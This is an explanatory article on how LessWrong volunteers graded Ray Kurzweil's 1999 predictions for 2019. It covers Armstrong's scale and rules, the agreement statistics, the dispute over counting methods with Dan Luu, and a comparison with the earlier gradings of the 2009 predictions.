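# Stuart Armstrong's volunteer grading of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

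## Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and how volunteers graded them

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist whose companies made text-scanning systems for blind people, music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. In January 1999 he published a book about the coming century that included a chapter describing life in 2019 in detail. In April 2020 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who had already checked Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, divided that chapter into 105 short statements. He asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, to judge which had come true. Thirty-four volunteers responded, and more than half of their grades were "False". How reliable that figure is depends on how Armstrong made the statements and who judged them.

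Below, a "statement" is one of Armstrong's 105 short claims, a "grader" is a volunteer who judged them (Armstrong wrote "assessor"), and a "grade" is one grader's judgement of one statement.

### The book and its chapter on 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil derived his forecasts from what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that technology is an evolutionary process, in which each advance supplies tools for the next. The time between important advances therefore keeps shrinking, and the computing power a dollar buys grows exponentially. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2020 and another computing technology to take over without a pause.

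The last part of the book applies this to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, with a chapter for each. 2019 matters in the scheme because Kurzweil thought computers would match the speed and memory of the human brain around then. He predicted that a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of a thousand brains by 2029, and that no clear line would remain between people and machines by 2099.

Kurzweil wrote these chapters in the present tense, as though he were reporting from the year in the title. "Keyboards are rare, although they still exist," he writes of 2019. "Household robots for performing cleaning and other chores are now ubiquitous and reliable." The present tense makes the chapters lively, but they lack the probabilities and ranges of years that forecasts usually include. They also describe things that were already true in 1999 in the same way as things he expected to happen.

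The 2019 chapter covers ten subjects, including computer hardware, education, warfare, medicine and philosophy. Some of its predictions are numerical: a $4,000 device will perform 20 million billion calculations a second, roughly Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, and life expectancy will have passed one hundred. Kurzweil also predicts that some things will not have happened yet, such as computers passing a valid Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) or more than a small percentage of blind people using retinal implants. Many predictions depend on a vague word such as "routinely", "most" or "widely", so two honest readers could disagree about the same prediction.

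### How the 2020 exercise began

Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the profile *Stuart Armstrong* on the OECD's AI policy website, OECD.AI. His research there centred on the safety and possibilities of AI, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He had long been interested in forecasting. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's book among its five case studies, along with older examples such as the Dartmouth conference and the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room paper.

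Armstrong explained why he wanted to grade Kurzweil's predictions in *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, his 2012 appeal for volunteers. He argued that predictions are easy to make, that checking them is hard and rare, and that a track record is the best way to identify a true expert. That first round of grading covered Kurzweil's chapter on 2009, and Armstrong published the outcome in January 2013 as *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*.

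Seven years later, a reader commented under the old post that another decade had passed, so somebody could now grade the predictions for 2019 too. After skimming them, the reader thought Kurzweil's hardware claims looked bad, since carbon nanotube chips were not even close, but that several software claims had come true within the last few years, including live captioning and translation apps usable in ordinary conversation. The reply, "Going for it here", linked to a new call for volunteers, which Armstrong had posted on 2 April 2020. He made a last appeal on 22 April and published the results on 6 May.

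### From a chapter to 105 statements

Armstrong later explained that he had included everything Kurzweil formulated as a prediction, without asking whether it was plausible or trivial. Statement 20, for instance, is that people now fully recognise the brain as a set of many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. One reader objected that this was an obvious fact rather than a prediction, since anatomists had agreed on its substance for a century or more, and suspected that Kurzweil had put it in only to lead up to the sentences after it. The reader seems right about Kurzweil's purpose, but including every prediction meant that Armstrong's own opinion of Kurzweil could not influence the selection.

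The numbering suggests that nearly every statement was a single sentence from the chapter. Statement 86 is the last sentence under the sixth of the chapter's ten headings, and the remaining four headings contain exactly nineteen sentences, which brings the total to 105. The claims in the dialogue at the end of the chapter therefore seem not to have been graded. In that dialogue, Molly, a fictional woman living in 2019, tells Kurzweil about her family and about a bioterror attack in 2013.

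Each graded statement is a sentence, and some sentences claim much more than others. Statement 1 says that computers are largely invisible and sit in "walls, tables, chairs, desks, clothing, jewelry, and bodies", and a grader had to give the whole list a single grade. In the passage on education, "All students use computation" is one statement, and the next sentence, on how rarely a student lacks a computer, is another. Each statement counts once in the totals, regardless of how much it claims.

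A sentence taken out of its paragraph can also be unclear. For example, Kurzweil writes that "it is often the preferred mode of interaction", where "it" means touching another person through a virtual-reality booth. Armstrong added context in square brackets at the start of such statements and told graders not to grade the bracketed part. Graders who needed more context could consult a PDF with all the statements in their original order.

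### The scale and the instructions

Armstrong set out the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). Each volunteer received a file with all 105 statements in random order, worked down it from the top, and entered a number beside each statement:

- 1: True
- 2: Weakly True
- 3: Cannot decide
- 4: Weakly False
- 5: False

Armstrong asked each volunteer to grade at least ten statements. The statements came in random order, so anyone who stopped after ten had graded a random ten. If everyone had started at the beginning of the chapter and stopped at different points, the passages on computer hardware would have received many grades and those on medicine very few.

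Where Kurzweil's wording was ambiguous, graders were to use their intuitive reading of it. One volunteer did not understand statement 86, which says that the difference between people who are "productively" engaged and people who are not "is not always clear", and asked whether it was about telling when employees were working and when they were shirking. The reply was only that this seemed a fair way to read it. Kurzweil's sentence that the majority of "meetings" do not require physical proximity is also ambiguous. It was arguably true well before 2019 if it means that most meetings could take place at a distance, but false if it means that most of them did. Because each grader could choose a reading, some of the disagreement between graders is about what Kurzweil meant and has little to do with the state of the world.

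Another rule told graders to consider only whether a claim was accurate, and to ignore how trivial or specific it was. In April 2020, Armstrong illustrated this with two invented predictions. The first, that people will breathe oxygen, counts as true. The second, that a major pandemic will strike in 2018, driving people into quarantine and crashing economies, counts as false or weakly false because the date is wrong, though it would count as true or weakly true if it said "around 2018". Most people would be far more impressed by a pandemic prediction that was two years early than by the oxygen prediction, yet the oxygen prediction gets the better grade. Ignoring how hard a prediction was to make simplifies grading, but it means that a grade of 1 is not by itself evidence of foresight.

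The last important rule was that graders should judge whether a statement was true in 2019, disregarding any recent effects of COVID-19. When the call went out, schools and offices in much of the world had just closed, and parts of Kurzweil's chapter read like a description of the present. He had written that human teachers are often not in the student's vicinity, and that even when students gather to socialise, they often do so from far apart. One commenter remarked that the remote-learning predictions suffered from being about 2019 and not 2020. Another would not have given Kurzweil credit in either year, because he had described remote teaching as normal, whereas the lockdowns were a temporary response to extraordinary circumstances. Armstrong admitted that he had hesitated, but he settled on 2019 because nobody yet knew which of the changes would last.

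The rule mattered for those few statements. After the results came out, a reader observed that two of the predictions, on remote teaching and remote meetings, had gone from false to true between 2019 and 2020 because of a virus, not any direct advance in technology. Graders who judged by conditions in April 2020 would have credited Kurzweil with a success that had nothing to do with his theory.

### Who took part, and how much they graded

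Of the 46 volunteers who gave a working email address, 34 returned a file, and 24 of those graded all 105 statements. Together the 34 produced 3,078 grades, or about 91 each.

The 34 volunteers gave 3,078 grades, 86% of the 3,570 there would have been if everyone had graded all 105 statements. The 24 who finished the list gave 2,520 of them, and the other ten gave 558, an average of about 56 each. A typical statement therefore received around 29 grades. The grading of the 2009 predictions had nine direct volunteers for 172 statements and used longer instructions, according to Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013).

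With this much coverage, missing answers are a small problem. Armstrong changed five question marks in the graders' answers to a 3, "Cannot decide". Four graders had skipped some statements instead of working straight down the list. Skipping is potentially worse than stopping early, because people may skip the statements they find confusing, which would leave a non-random sample. Armstrong recalculated the results without these four graders, found no change to two significant figures, and kept their grades in.

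One commenter worried more about the direction of the scale. On Armstrong's scale a low number means true, but people who half remembered the instructions could easily think that 5 meant most true and reverse all their grades. The commenter advised Armstrong to compare graders and ask the outliers whether they had reversed the numbers. Armstrong agreed, and said he would look for statements on which nearly everyone gave the same verdict and check whether anyone was systematically on the wrong side. In the final file, five statements received a 5 from everyone who graded them, so none of the 24 people who graded every statement had the scale backwards there.

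There is no such check on the choice of graders. They were readers of a single forum who had volunteered for this task. Armstrong thanked fifteen of them by name, and the rest stayed anonymous. The named graders include Nuño Sempere, who wrote a monthly newsletter on forecasting, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led work on the scenario *AI 2027*. Such people probably know more about the state of technology than a random sample of the public, but they are also more likely to have settled views about futurists. The graders were asked for a "best estimate" and did not have to look anything up or cite sources. The instructions also did not specify which country a word like "routinely" referred to.

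The graders also knew whose predictions they were judging. Armstrong had defended this in 2012 by saying that Kurzweil's predictions were too famous for him to find many people who followed technology and hadn't already heard of them. Several readers doubted this. One proposed recruiting strangers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and another suggested asking each grader whether they thought Kurzweil had made the prediction. Armstrong said he would look into Mechanical Turk, but he pointed out that anyone who searched the web for evidence would soon discover the source. There was some reason to worry about bias, since one person who signed up that year said in advance that they thought a later book of Kurzweil's was thoroughly wrongheaded and that they expected few of the predictions to hold. The 2020 call for volunteers again named Kurzweil in its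 title, and the sign-up form asked for a name or pseudonym and an email address but didn't ask what volunteers already thought of him.

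## What the graders found, and how the totals should be read

Of the 3,078 grades, pooled across all graders and statements, about 12% were True, 12% Weakly True, 10% Cannot decide, 15% Weakly False and just over half False. Armstrong (2020) presented these shares in a graph in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* and wrote that more than half were "strongly wrong". Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the False share as 52%, while a LessWrong reader who listed the same other four shares gives 50%. Those lists add up to 101% and 99%, so the actual figure is probably about 51%. The average grade is about 3.8, close to Weakly False (4).

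The pooled shares combine statements that all the graders rejected with statements on which they disagreed completely. Telling the two apart requires looking at the grades for each statement.

### How far the graders agreed

Armstrong measured agreement by the standard deviation of each statement's grades, which is how far they spread around their average. It is 0 if everyone gives the same grade and 2, the maximum, if half the graders say True and half say False. For statement 1, about computers hidden in walls, furniture and clothing, it was 0.84. Across the 105 statements it ranged from 0 to 1.7 and averaged 0.97, which Armstrong described as a medium tendency to agree.

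He compared this with 1.4, the value that results when graders use all five grades equally often, but half of their grades were 5s. If they had assigned grades at random in the same overall proportions they actually used, the standard deviation for a typical statement would have been about 1.5. The actual average is well below that. In terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation), very roughly half of the variation in the grades seems to have come from some statements being truer than others, and the other half from graders disagreeing about the same statement.

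A standard deviation of 1 can also describe quite different situations. It is 1 if fifteen of thirty graders choose Cannot decide and the other fifteen choose False. It is almost exactly the same if twenty-eight choose False and two choose True, even though that is a near-consensus and the two dissenters may have misread the prediction.

### Five unanimous failures

Everyone agreed on only five statements, and on all five the verdict was False:

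- 51: phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images, projected through displays that send pictures straight into the eye.
- 55: a person can therefore be fooled about whether somebody else is physically present.
- 59: an "all-enveloping tactile environment", which simulates touch over the whole body, is widely available and fully convincing.
- 62: these technologies are popular for medical examinations and for sex.
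- 63: people often prefer this way of interacting even when a human partner is nearby.

All five concern virtual presence or virtual touch. Armstrong remarked that Kurzweil suffered a lot from his predictions about virtual reality, and that technologists always seem convinced that it is imminent.

These five statements failed because of one or two wrong assumptions about hardware. If no convincing tactile environment exists, then statement 59 is false, and the technology can't be popular with doctors or preferred by couples either. Statements 51 and 55 depend in a similar way on the displays. Kurzweil described the consequences of his assumptions over several sentences, and Armstrong's method counted each sentence as a separate error. If the hardware had arrived, the same method would have counted several correct predictions.

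These five statements make up just under 5% of the list, but they supplied about a tenth of all the False grades because every grade they received was a 5. Without them, the pooled share for False would drop to 49 or 50%, and "more than half" would no longer clearly be true. Other statements depend on the same assumptions. In the book, as quoted in the forum thread *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*, the sentence after statement 59 adds that the environment's resolution "equals or exceeds that of human touch". That sentence is presumably statement 60, and at least one grader gave it something other than False, though it is hard to see how it could be true if 59 is not. The 105 statements are not independent tests of Kurzweil's foresight, and a margin of error that treated them as independent would be too narrow.

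A commenter on the results looked for groupings across the whole list with principal component analysis, which searches a table of numbers for a few patterns that account for most of the variation. The first component explained 14% of the variance, and the next three explained 11%, 9% and 8%. The first would have explained much more if the graders had divided into technological optimists and pessimists who disagreed about everything. A plot of the statements also showed no clear pattern. The commenter thought some of the smaller components might correspond to batches of related statements, such as those on virtual reality, but admitted to possibly having used the software wrongly.

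This is only weak evidence that the statements are independent. If roughly half of the variation comes from some statements being truer than others, an analysis that included those differences should have found a first component far larger than 14%. Either something did go wrong in the calculation, or it covered only how individual graders differed from each statement's average. In the second case, the five unanimous statements contributed nothing, and the analysis could miss statements that failed together for the same reason.

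### The truest statements, and the ones that divided the graders

Statement 83, "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue," had the best average grade, 1.3 (lower means truer). Statement 82 was next, at 1.4. It says that people try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy remains a major political and social issue because databases record almost everything a person does.

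Armstrong defended both statements. He wrote that statement 83 may look trivial in retrospect, but that in 1999 many people expected utopian changes, and it was not certain that an underclass would still be an issue. He considered statement 82 "truly non-trivial" for its time. He has a good case on 82, which combines strong encryption with mass data collection, since one might have expected these to work against each other. Still, both statements predict that an existing problem will continue, and neither depends on computing power growing at the rate Kurzweil expected. The two best grades therefore provide little support for Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns.

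The graders disagreed most about statement 37, the prediction that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". The standard deviation of its grades was 1.7, which on a five-point scale is possible only if more than half of the graders chose True or False outright, with some at each end. Armstrong suggested that they had different ideas of "everywhere" and "rarely", or were thinking of different students. For example, a grader who pictured an American university and one who pictured a village school in a poor country could honestly have chosen opposite ends of the scale.

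Statement 16, with a standard deviation of 1.6, is clearer. It says that electronic devices have "fully replaced" rotating memories (such as hard disks) and other electromechanical computing devices. Armstrong acknowledged that the word "fully" might have caused trouble, but he considered the prediction simply false. Many new laptops in 2019 had storage without moving parts, but data centres still relied heavily on hard disks. The graders disagreed more about how lenient to be than about what the sentence means. Those who said True were presumably giving Kurzweil credit for the direction of the change, while those who said False were holding him to the word "fully".

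More than 46% of the graders chose Cannot decide for statement 20, on the specialised regions of the brain, compared with 10% for the list as a whole. Armstrong suggested that "fully recognized" may be too ambiguous to judge, or that the graders may have shared one reader's objection that the statement was an obvious fact. That reader had considered a more charitable interpretation, that Kurzweil meant the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would turn out to consist of many differently built regions. This would have been a real claim, but the reader rejected the interpretation because Kurzweil argued in a 2012 book that the neocortex is much the same throughout.

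An obvious fact about the brain deserves a 1 under the triviality rule in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*. Some graders may have chosen a 3 because they didn't know the neuroscience, and others may have chosen it to protest that there was nothing to grade. A 3 counts in the averages as halfway between True and False, although a grader who chooses it doesn't mean that the statement is half true.

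### A share of grades is not a share of predictions

Slashdot, a technology news site, reported in June 2020 that the graders had categorised "just 12% of Kurzweil's predictions as true". In fact, 12% was the share of grades that were True, not the share of predictions. One reader of the article thought 25% was pretty good, apparently adding True and Weakly True together. Another asked whether the statements on the underclass and on privacy were the only two Kurzweil had got right.

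In 2022, the programmer and essayist Dan Luu objected to this reading in an appendix to a long review of futurists' track records. Luu wrote that adding up the grades across all the statements produces a "nonsensical number" that gives very little insight into how many of the predictions are true.

The pooled share of True grades doesn't show how many predictions came true. Suppose ten graders each judge the same ten statements, making 100 grades. If each statement gets one True and nine Falses, the pooled share of True is 10%, even though most graders judged each statement false. If all ten graders instead call the first statement True and the other nine False, the share is still 10%, but the graders agree unanimously that one prediction came true.

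One LessWrong reader tried something close to that. The reader had forecast, before seeing the 2019 results, that 35 to 45% would be False, which was too low. The reader then noticed that the other four categories were fairly even, at 10 to 15% each, and proposed that most of the predictions were totally false and the rest were spread evenly over the degrees of truth. That would produce the observed totals, but so would disagreement among graders about many of the statements, and the scores of the individual statements fit disagreement better.

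### Counting statements instead

Luu rounded each statement's mean score to the nearest grade. Only 3 of the 105 statements round to True, with means of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.45; the next lowest is 1.6. Another 32 have means of 4.5 or more and round to False. Luu concluded that anyone who quotes 12% is rounding up an accuracy of perhaps 3%.

The same recount also reduces the failures. Only 32 statements, 30% of the list, round to False, while 70, two thirds of the list, round to one of the three grades between True and False. Luu drew attention to the drop in True from 12% to 3%, which makes Kurzweil look worse, but by the same rule, it is no longer correct to say that more than half of his predictions were False.

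Mean scores are also biased. The lowest grade is 1, so any disagreement about a true statement raises its mean, and no other grade can offset the increase. If 26 of 30 graders (87%) say True and four say False, the mean is 1.53, which is too high for the statement to count as true. Grades of 3 have a similar effect. Even if every grader who reached a verdict on statement 20 had called it True, its mean would have been about 1.9.

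A LessWrong writer who replied to Luu made much the same complaint, that requiring a mean below 1.5 gives too much weight to outliers, who may have read the statement differently or may just be wrong. The writer removed nine graders who had left substantial gaps and recounted the statements under several rules. One rule uses the median, which is the middle grade when a statement's grades are put in order, and another uses the modal grade, which is the one the statement received most often.

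| Rule for counting a statement as true | Statements | Share of the 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median grade is True | 6 | 6% |
| Mean score below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Modal grade is True | 14 | 13% |

Six statements had a median grade of 1, which means that at least half of the graders marked them True. For another eight, True was the most common grade, but no more than half of the graders chose it.

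Statement 47, on cochlear implants, shows how this happens. These devices let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, and Kurzweil predicted that they would be "very effective" and "widely used". The modal grade was True, but the mean was about 2.5 because many graders gave a 4 (Weakly False) or a 5 (False). For instance, thirty grades would produce this result if eleven were True, six Weakly True, four Cannot decide, five Weakly False and four False. The mode would then be True, the median Weakly True, and the mean midway between Weakly True and Cannot decide.

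The writer of the reply thought the prediction was underspecified, and that graders either had different ideas of what "widely used" meant or had the same idea and didn't look up the numbers. Luu looked for numbers, found that the implantation rate had risen slowly and steadily since 1999, and called the prediction correct but safe. Luu was the strictest of the critics, but this verdict matched the result under the most lenient rule in the table.

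Another disagreement was over near misses. Luu suggested that any grade other than True can count as false if one reads the predictions as written. The objection in the reply was that this lumps together very different errors. Someone who in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and saw it happen in 2011 was technically wrong, but not in the same way as someone who predicted an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Luu's reading is defensible for a chapter with a year in its title, but it discards information the graders provided.

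The writer thought it was a mistake to defer to the graders' aggregate verdicts at all, and did not treat any of the four counts as the real answer. Of the 14 statements with a modal grade of True, the writer judged eight to be true, and perhaps five or six of those to be non-trivial.

### What the pooled share does measure

Luu objects to the pooled share partly because some grades are missing. Luu conceded that if everyone had graded every statement, the total could be used for something, though not as a score for accuracy. But graders had skipped statements arbitrarily, so some statements count more than others.

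The distortion is small in this data, as Armstrong's check on the graders who skipped around had suggested. Every statement received between 24 and 34 grades, so no statement can have counted for much more than the average. When the reply to Luu excluded nine graders, none of the four counts in the table changed.

Luu is right, though, that the pooled share would not be an accuracy score even with complete data. Suppose that G graders all judge S statements, and that t of them call a given statement True. The pooled share for True is the sum of all the t's divided by G × S. This equals the average across statements of t/G, the proportion of graders who called the statement True. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen grader calls a randomly chosen statement True. The pooled share is coherent and, unlike the counts in the table, has the advantage of not needing a cut-off. A disputed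 statement gets partial credit. With the invented grades above, the cochlear implant statement would count as 11/30 of a true prediction, whereas the other rules would count it as one or none.

Twelve percent of 105 is about 13, but that total is the sum of many such fractions and doesn't correspond to 13 particular predictions.

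## The earlier grading of the 2009 predictions, and what the comparison shows

Several people had graded Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 before Armstrong turned to 2019. Kurzweil graded it twice, Armstrong and one of his readers each graded a small sample, and two groups of volunteers graded the whole chapter. Their estimates of the share of predictions that came true range from 10–20% to 94%. Any comparison with the 2019 results depends on which estimate one uses and how the grader arrived at it.

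### Kurzweil's scores for himself

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. By his count 89 were entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct and 2 about ten years off, and one, which he had meant as a joke, was wrong. The science journalist John Rennie reported this tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). The entirely and essentially correct predictions add up to 102 of 108, or 94%.

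In October, Kurzweil (2010) published a longer analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. The partially correct group had grown from 3 to 17, so he was somewhat harder on himself this time.

"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction had missed the end of 2009 but would probably come true within a year or two. Kurzweil argued that he had dated his predictions by decade, while his critics thought such things were decades or centuries away. His example was his bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own view of the future will still have been right. This argument seems fair for a claim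 that most people consider absurd, but less convincing for products that companies were already developing in 1999. One LessWrong reader remarked that a prediction can only impress by its timing when everyone already agrees that the thing is coming within ten years.

But lateness accounts for only 12 of the 127 successes, and most of the dispute was about the other 115. Kurzweil had predicted, for example, that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use, and he told Anissimov that many if not most chips were now three-dimensional. Rennie called this wrong. He cited a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market. By October Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He quoted a similar 6%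 forecast himself but still maintained that the prediction was true.

Rennie also found Kurzweil inconsistent about how closely his wording should be read. Kurzweil complained that critics read him too literally, but when they said hardly anyone wore glasses that project images into the eye, he answered that he had never claimed such displays would be common.

Kurzweil's one good argument was that critics who pick out a handful of failures leave out most of the list, so their examples can't show how often he was right. A random sample of the predictions avoids that problem.

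### Ten predictions, graded twice

In 2012 Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and drew ten at random. He gave no credit for near misses, but he accepted anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because he felt that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format. He judged five of the ten true to some extent and four false to some extent, and he could not classify the remaining one. At least one of the five would have been false without the extra two years.

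Armstrong then calculated how much such a small sample could show. He assumed that each prediction had the same unknown probability *p* of being true, and initially treated every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After five successes and four failures, the probability of each value is proportional to *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁴. (The unclassifiable prediction, which he counted as equally likely to be true or false, drops out.) The average of this distribution is 6/11, or about 55%, and the chance that *p* is at least as high as Kurzweil's 86% is below 1%. Even when Armstrong counted the two most doubtful predictions as true, 86% was still at the 94th percentile. If his ten verdicts are correct, an unlucky sample is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between his score and Kurzweil's.

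One reader graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at anyone else's verdicts, and called one true enough, one weakly true and eight false, with some hesitation about one of the eight. The reader put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20%, and thought their grades differed mainly because Armstrong accepted a paragraph as weakly true if most of it held, while the reader required every part to be basically right. Armstrong was surprised, since he had thought he was erring on the strict side.

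A rule like the reader's has a large effect on paragraphs that contain several claims. Suppose a paragraph makes four independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. All four will hold only 41% of the time, but at least three will hold 82% of the time. Two graders who agreed about every fact could then report scores that differ by a factor of two.

The reader added that Kurzweil would do better if graders scored each sentence separately, as the volunteers later did. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads, which steer cars automatically, would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong judged the whole paragraph false. One of the 2013 volunteers, who graded the two sentences separately, marked the first false and the second true, though it seemed only trivially true.

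### How the wording decides the verdict

Kurzweil's October analysis goes through all his predictions for 2009. The table compares how he, Armstrong and the stricter reader judged three of the ten paragraphs, all about computers.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Stricter reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing, and computer components communicate wirelessly | Correct | Weakly True | False |
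| People create the majority of text by dictating to a computer | Partially correct | False | False |
| Computers that understand spoken requests are ubiquitous | Partially correct | Weakly True | False |

Kurzweil predicted that cables would be "disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would use short-distance wireless links. In grading himself, he relied on the word "disappearing", arguing that wireless devices were spreading and that he had not written that cables would already be gone. Armstrong saw an office full of cables but gave some credit for the trend. The stricter reader focused on the list of components and pointed out that wired mice, displays and printers were still more common than wireless ones. Another reader found Kurzweil clearly right about microphones, clearly wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the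 other three components. Nobody disputed that wireless technology was on the rise, but they disagreed over whether Kurzweil had predicted a trend or a finished state, and his two sentences support both readings.

"Majority" is much clearer, since it means more than half. Kurzweil conceded that dictation did not produce the majority of text, but he called the prediction partially correct because dictation apps for phones had just become popular. He had also predicted that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcribers, but Armstrong cited an assessment by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it was nowhere near that level. All three graders could agree on what happened here, and they differed only in how much credit to give for the direction of change.

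The oddest result was that Kurzweil applied the word "ubiquitous" more strictly than Armstrong did. Armstrong took it to mean that one could find such systems everywhere, rather than that everyone had one, and thought that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, came close. Kurzweil admitted that these systems were not yet ubiquitous and probably would not be for several years.

### The volunteer gradings of 2013

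Armstrong then collected more opinions. He split the chapter into 172 statements and asked for graders on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine returned a total of 531 grades. Armstrong and colleagues report 146 True, 82 Weakly True, 58 Cannot decide, 73 Weakly False and 172 False. Armstrong reported 42% as True or Weakly True and 46% as False or Weakly False, though the first figure is closer to 43% by these counts.

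The instructions, which Armstrong printed in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, were stricter than those he wrote in 2020. Graders were to decide what a word like "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt when he was ambiguous, and ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. But a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011, and graders were to assume that Kurzweil meant the United States unless he specified otherwise.

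Nine volunteers graded the 172 statements, giving each only about three grades on average, compared with about 29 in 2020. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded the entire list and so supplied 172 of the 531 grades. To check whether she and the other prolific graders had skewed the result, Armstrong averaged across graders instead of grades, and the shares moved by only about one percentage point. Luu (2022), in *Futurist predictions*, considered the data too thin for any meaningful aggregate, partly because graders had chosen statements arbitrarily. The criticism about arbitrary choice seems too harsh, since Armstrong gave each volunteer a randomly ordered list and found only three departures from the order. But with about three grades per statement, it would make little sense to count individual predictions by their mean or most common grade, so a comparison with the 2019 predictions has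 to use the pooled shares.

Meanwhile Malo Bourgon organised a second grading on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work. About five people produced 204 grades, 171 of them first verdicts and 33 second opinions. They put only 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues regarded this result as less rigorous because the volunteers chose which statements to grade and did not work blind. The group covered every statement but one, which lessens the first concern. The Youtopia instructions also left out the rule to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, which may matter more. Without that rule, a grader could easily mark down a true sentence because the sentence before it was false.

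Neither group came close to Kurzweil's 86%. Dates don't explain the difference, because the allowance until 2011 covered most of what he called essentially correct. How he divided the text can't explain all of it either. One commenter suggested that Kurzweil might count a false claim and its consequences as one error where Armstrong counted four. But even if all 25 extra statements on Armstrong's list were errors of this kind, Kurzweil's score would still be 127 of 172, or 74%. Most of the remaining difference must come from how he read his own words and how he saw the state of technology in 2009. Another commenter proposed showing graders Kurzweil's arguments to see how many verdicts would change. A third wanted to compare the volunteers' reasons with Kurzweil's, but Armstrong replied that only about a quarter of the grades came with comments, and that he did not think the graders would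 want those published.

In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Armstrong and colleagues also inferred that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback, and that people should therefore trust his model of exponential growth in computing more than his judgement. The October analysis gives this some support, because Kurzweil found only three outright errors in 147 predictions, which left him few mistakes to learn from.

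### Did the 20-year predictions do worse?

| | 2013, direct volunteers | 2013, Youtopia | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 10 years, plus 2 allowed | 10 years, plus 2 allowed | 20 years |
| Statements | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Graders | 9 | about 5 | 34 |
| Grades | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| True or Weakly True | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| False or Weakly False | 46% | 57% | about 66% |

Armstrong concluded in 2020 that the predictions for 2019 had done considerably worse than those for 2009. The share graded on the true side was 18 points lower than among his direct volunteers in 2013, and the share on the false side was about 20 points higher. The differences from the Youtopia group were only 6 and about 9 points. The two 2013 groups differed by 12 points on the true side while grading the same text, so a change of graders alone could explain much of the drop. The 2020 figures are still worse than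 both earlier results, which is some evidence that the later predictions did do worse.

The two-year allowance made the gap look larger than it was. It gave the 2009 predictions a fifth more time than Kurzweil had specified, while the 2019 predictions got no extra time. In Armstrong's sample, at least one prediction in ten needed the allowance, and Kurzweil put 12 of his 147, or 8%, in the group that needed another year or two. These figures suggest an effect of perhaps 8 to 10 points, about half of the 18-point drop. The true effect could be larger, because Kurzweil cited some evidence from after 2009, such as the iPad, for predictions he called correct. The 2013 graders, unlike the 2020 graders, were also told to think of the United States, which probably raised the 2009 score because new technology tends to spread there early.

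The rules about ambiguity had the opposite effect. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked graders only to read unclear words intuitively, which is more lenient than denying Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. If the graders followed their instructions, an equally strict reading in both years would have widened the gap, though it is hard to estimate by how much. The two gradings of Armstrong's ten paragraphs differed by at least 30 points, which suggests that strictness could outweigh the allowance for lateness. But those graders were scoring whole paragraphs, and strictness matters less for single sentences.

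The effect of the choice of graders is even less clear. Some of the 2013 volunteers may have come from a forum for people who enjoy futurism, and they may have been kinder to Kurzweil than LessWrong's readers were in 2020. The larger number of graders in 2020 makes that result steadier but does not by itself raise or lower the score.

The two chapters also cover different technologies. Much of the 2009 chapter is about laptops, wireless networks, downloads and electronic books, while the 2019 chapter contains many claims about convincing virtual touch and other technology that barely existed in 1999. Forecasters naturally make bolder claims about more distant dates, so some of this difference comes from the longer horizon itself. But the comparison doesn't show whether Kurzweil would have done worse at 20 years than at 10 on equally difficult predictions.

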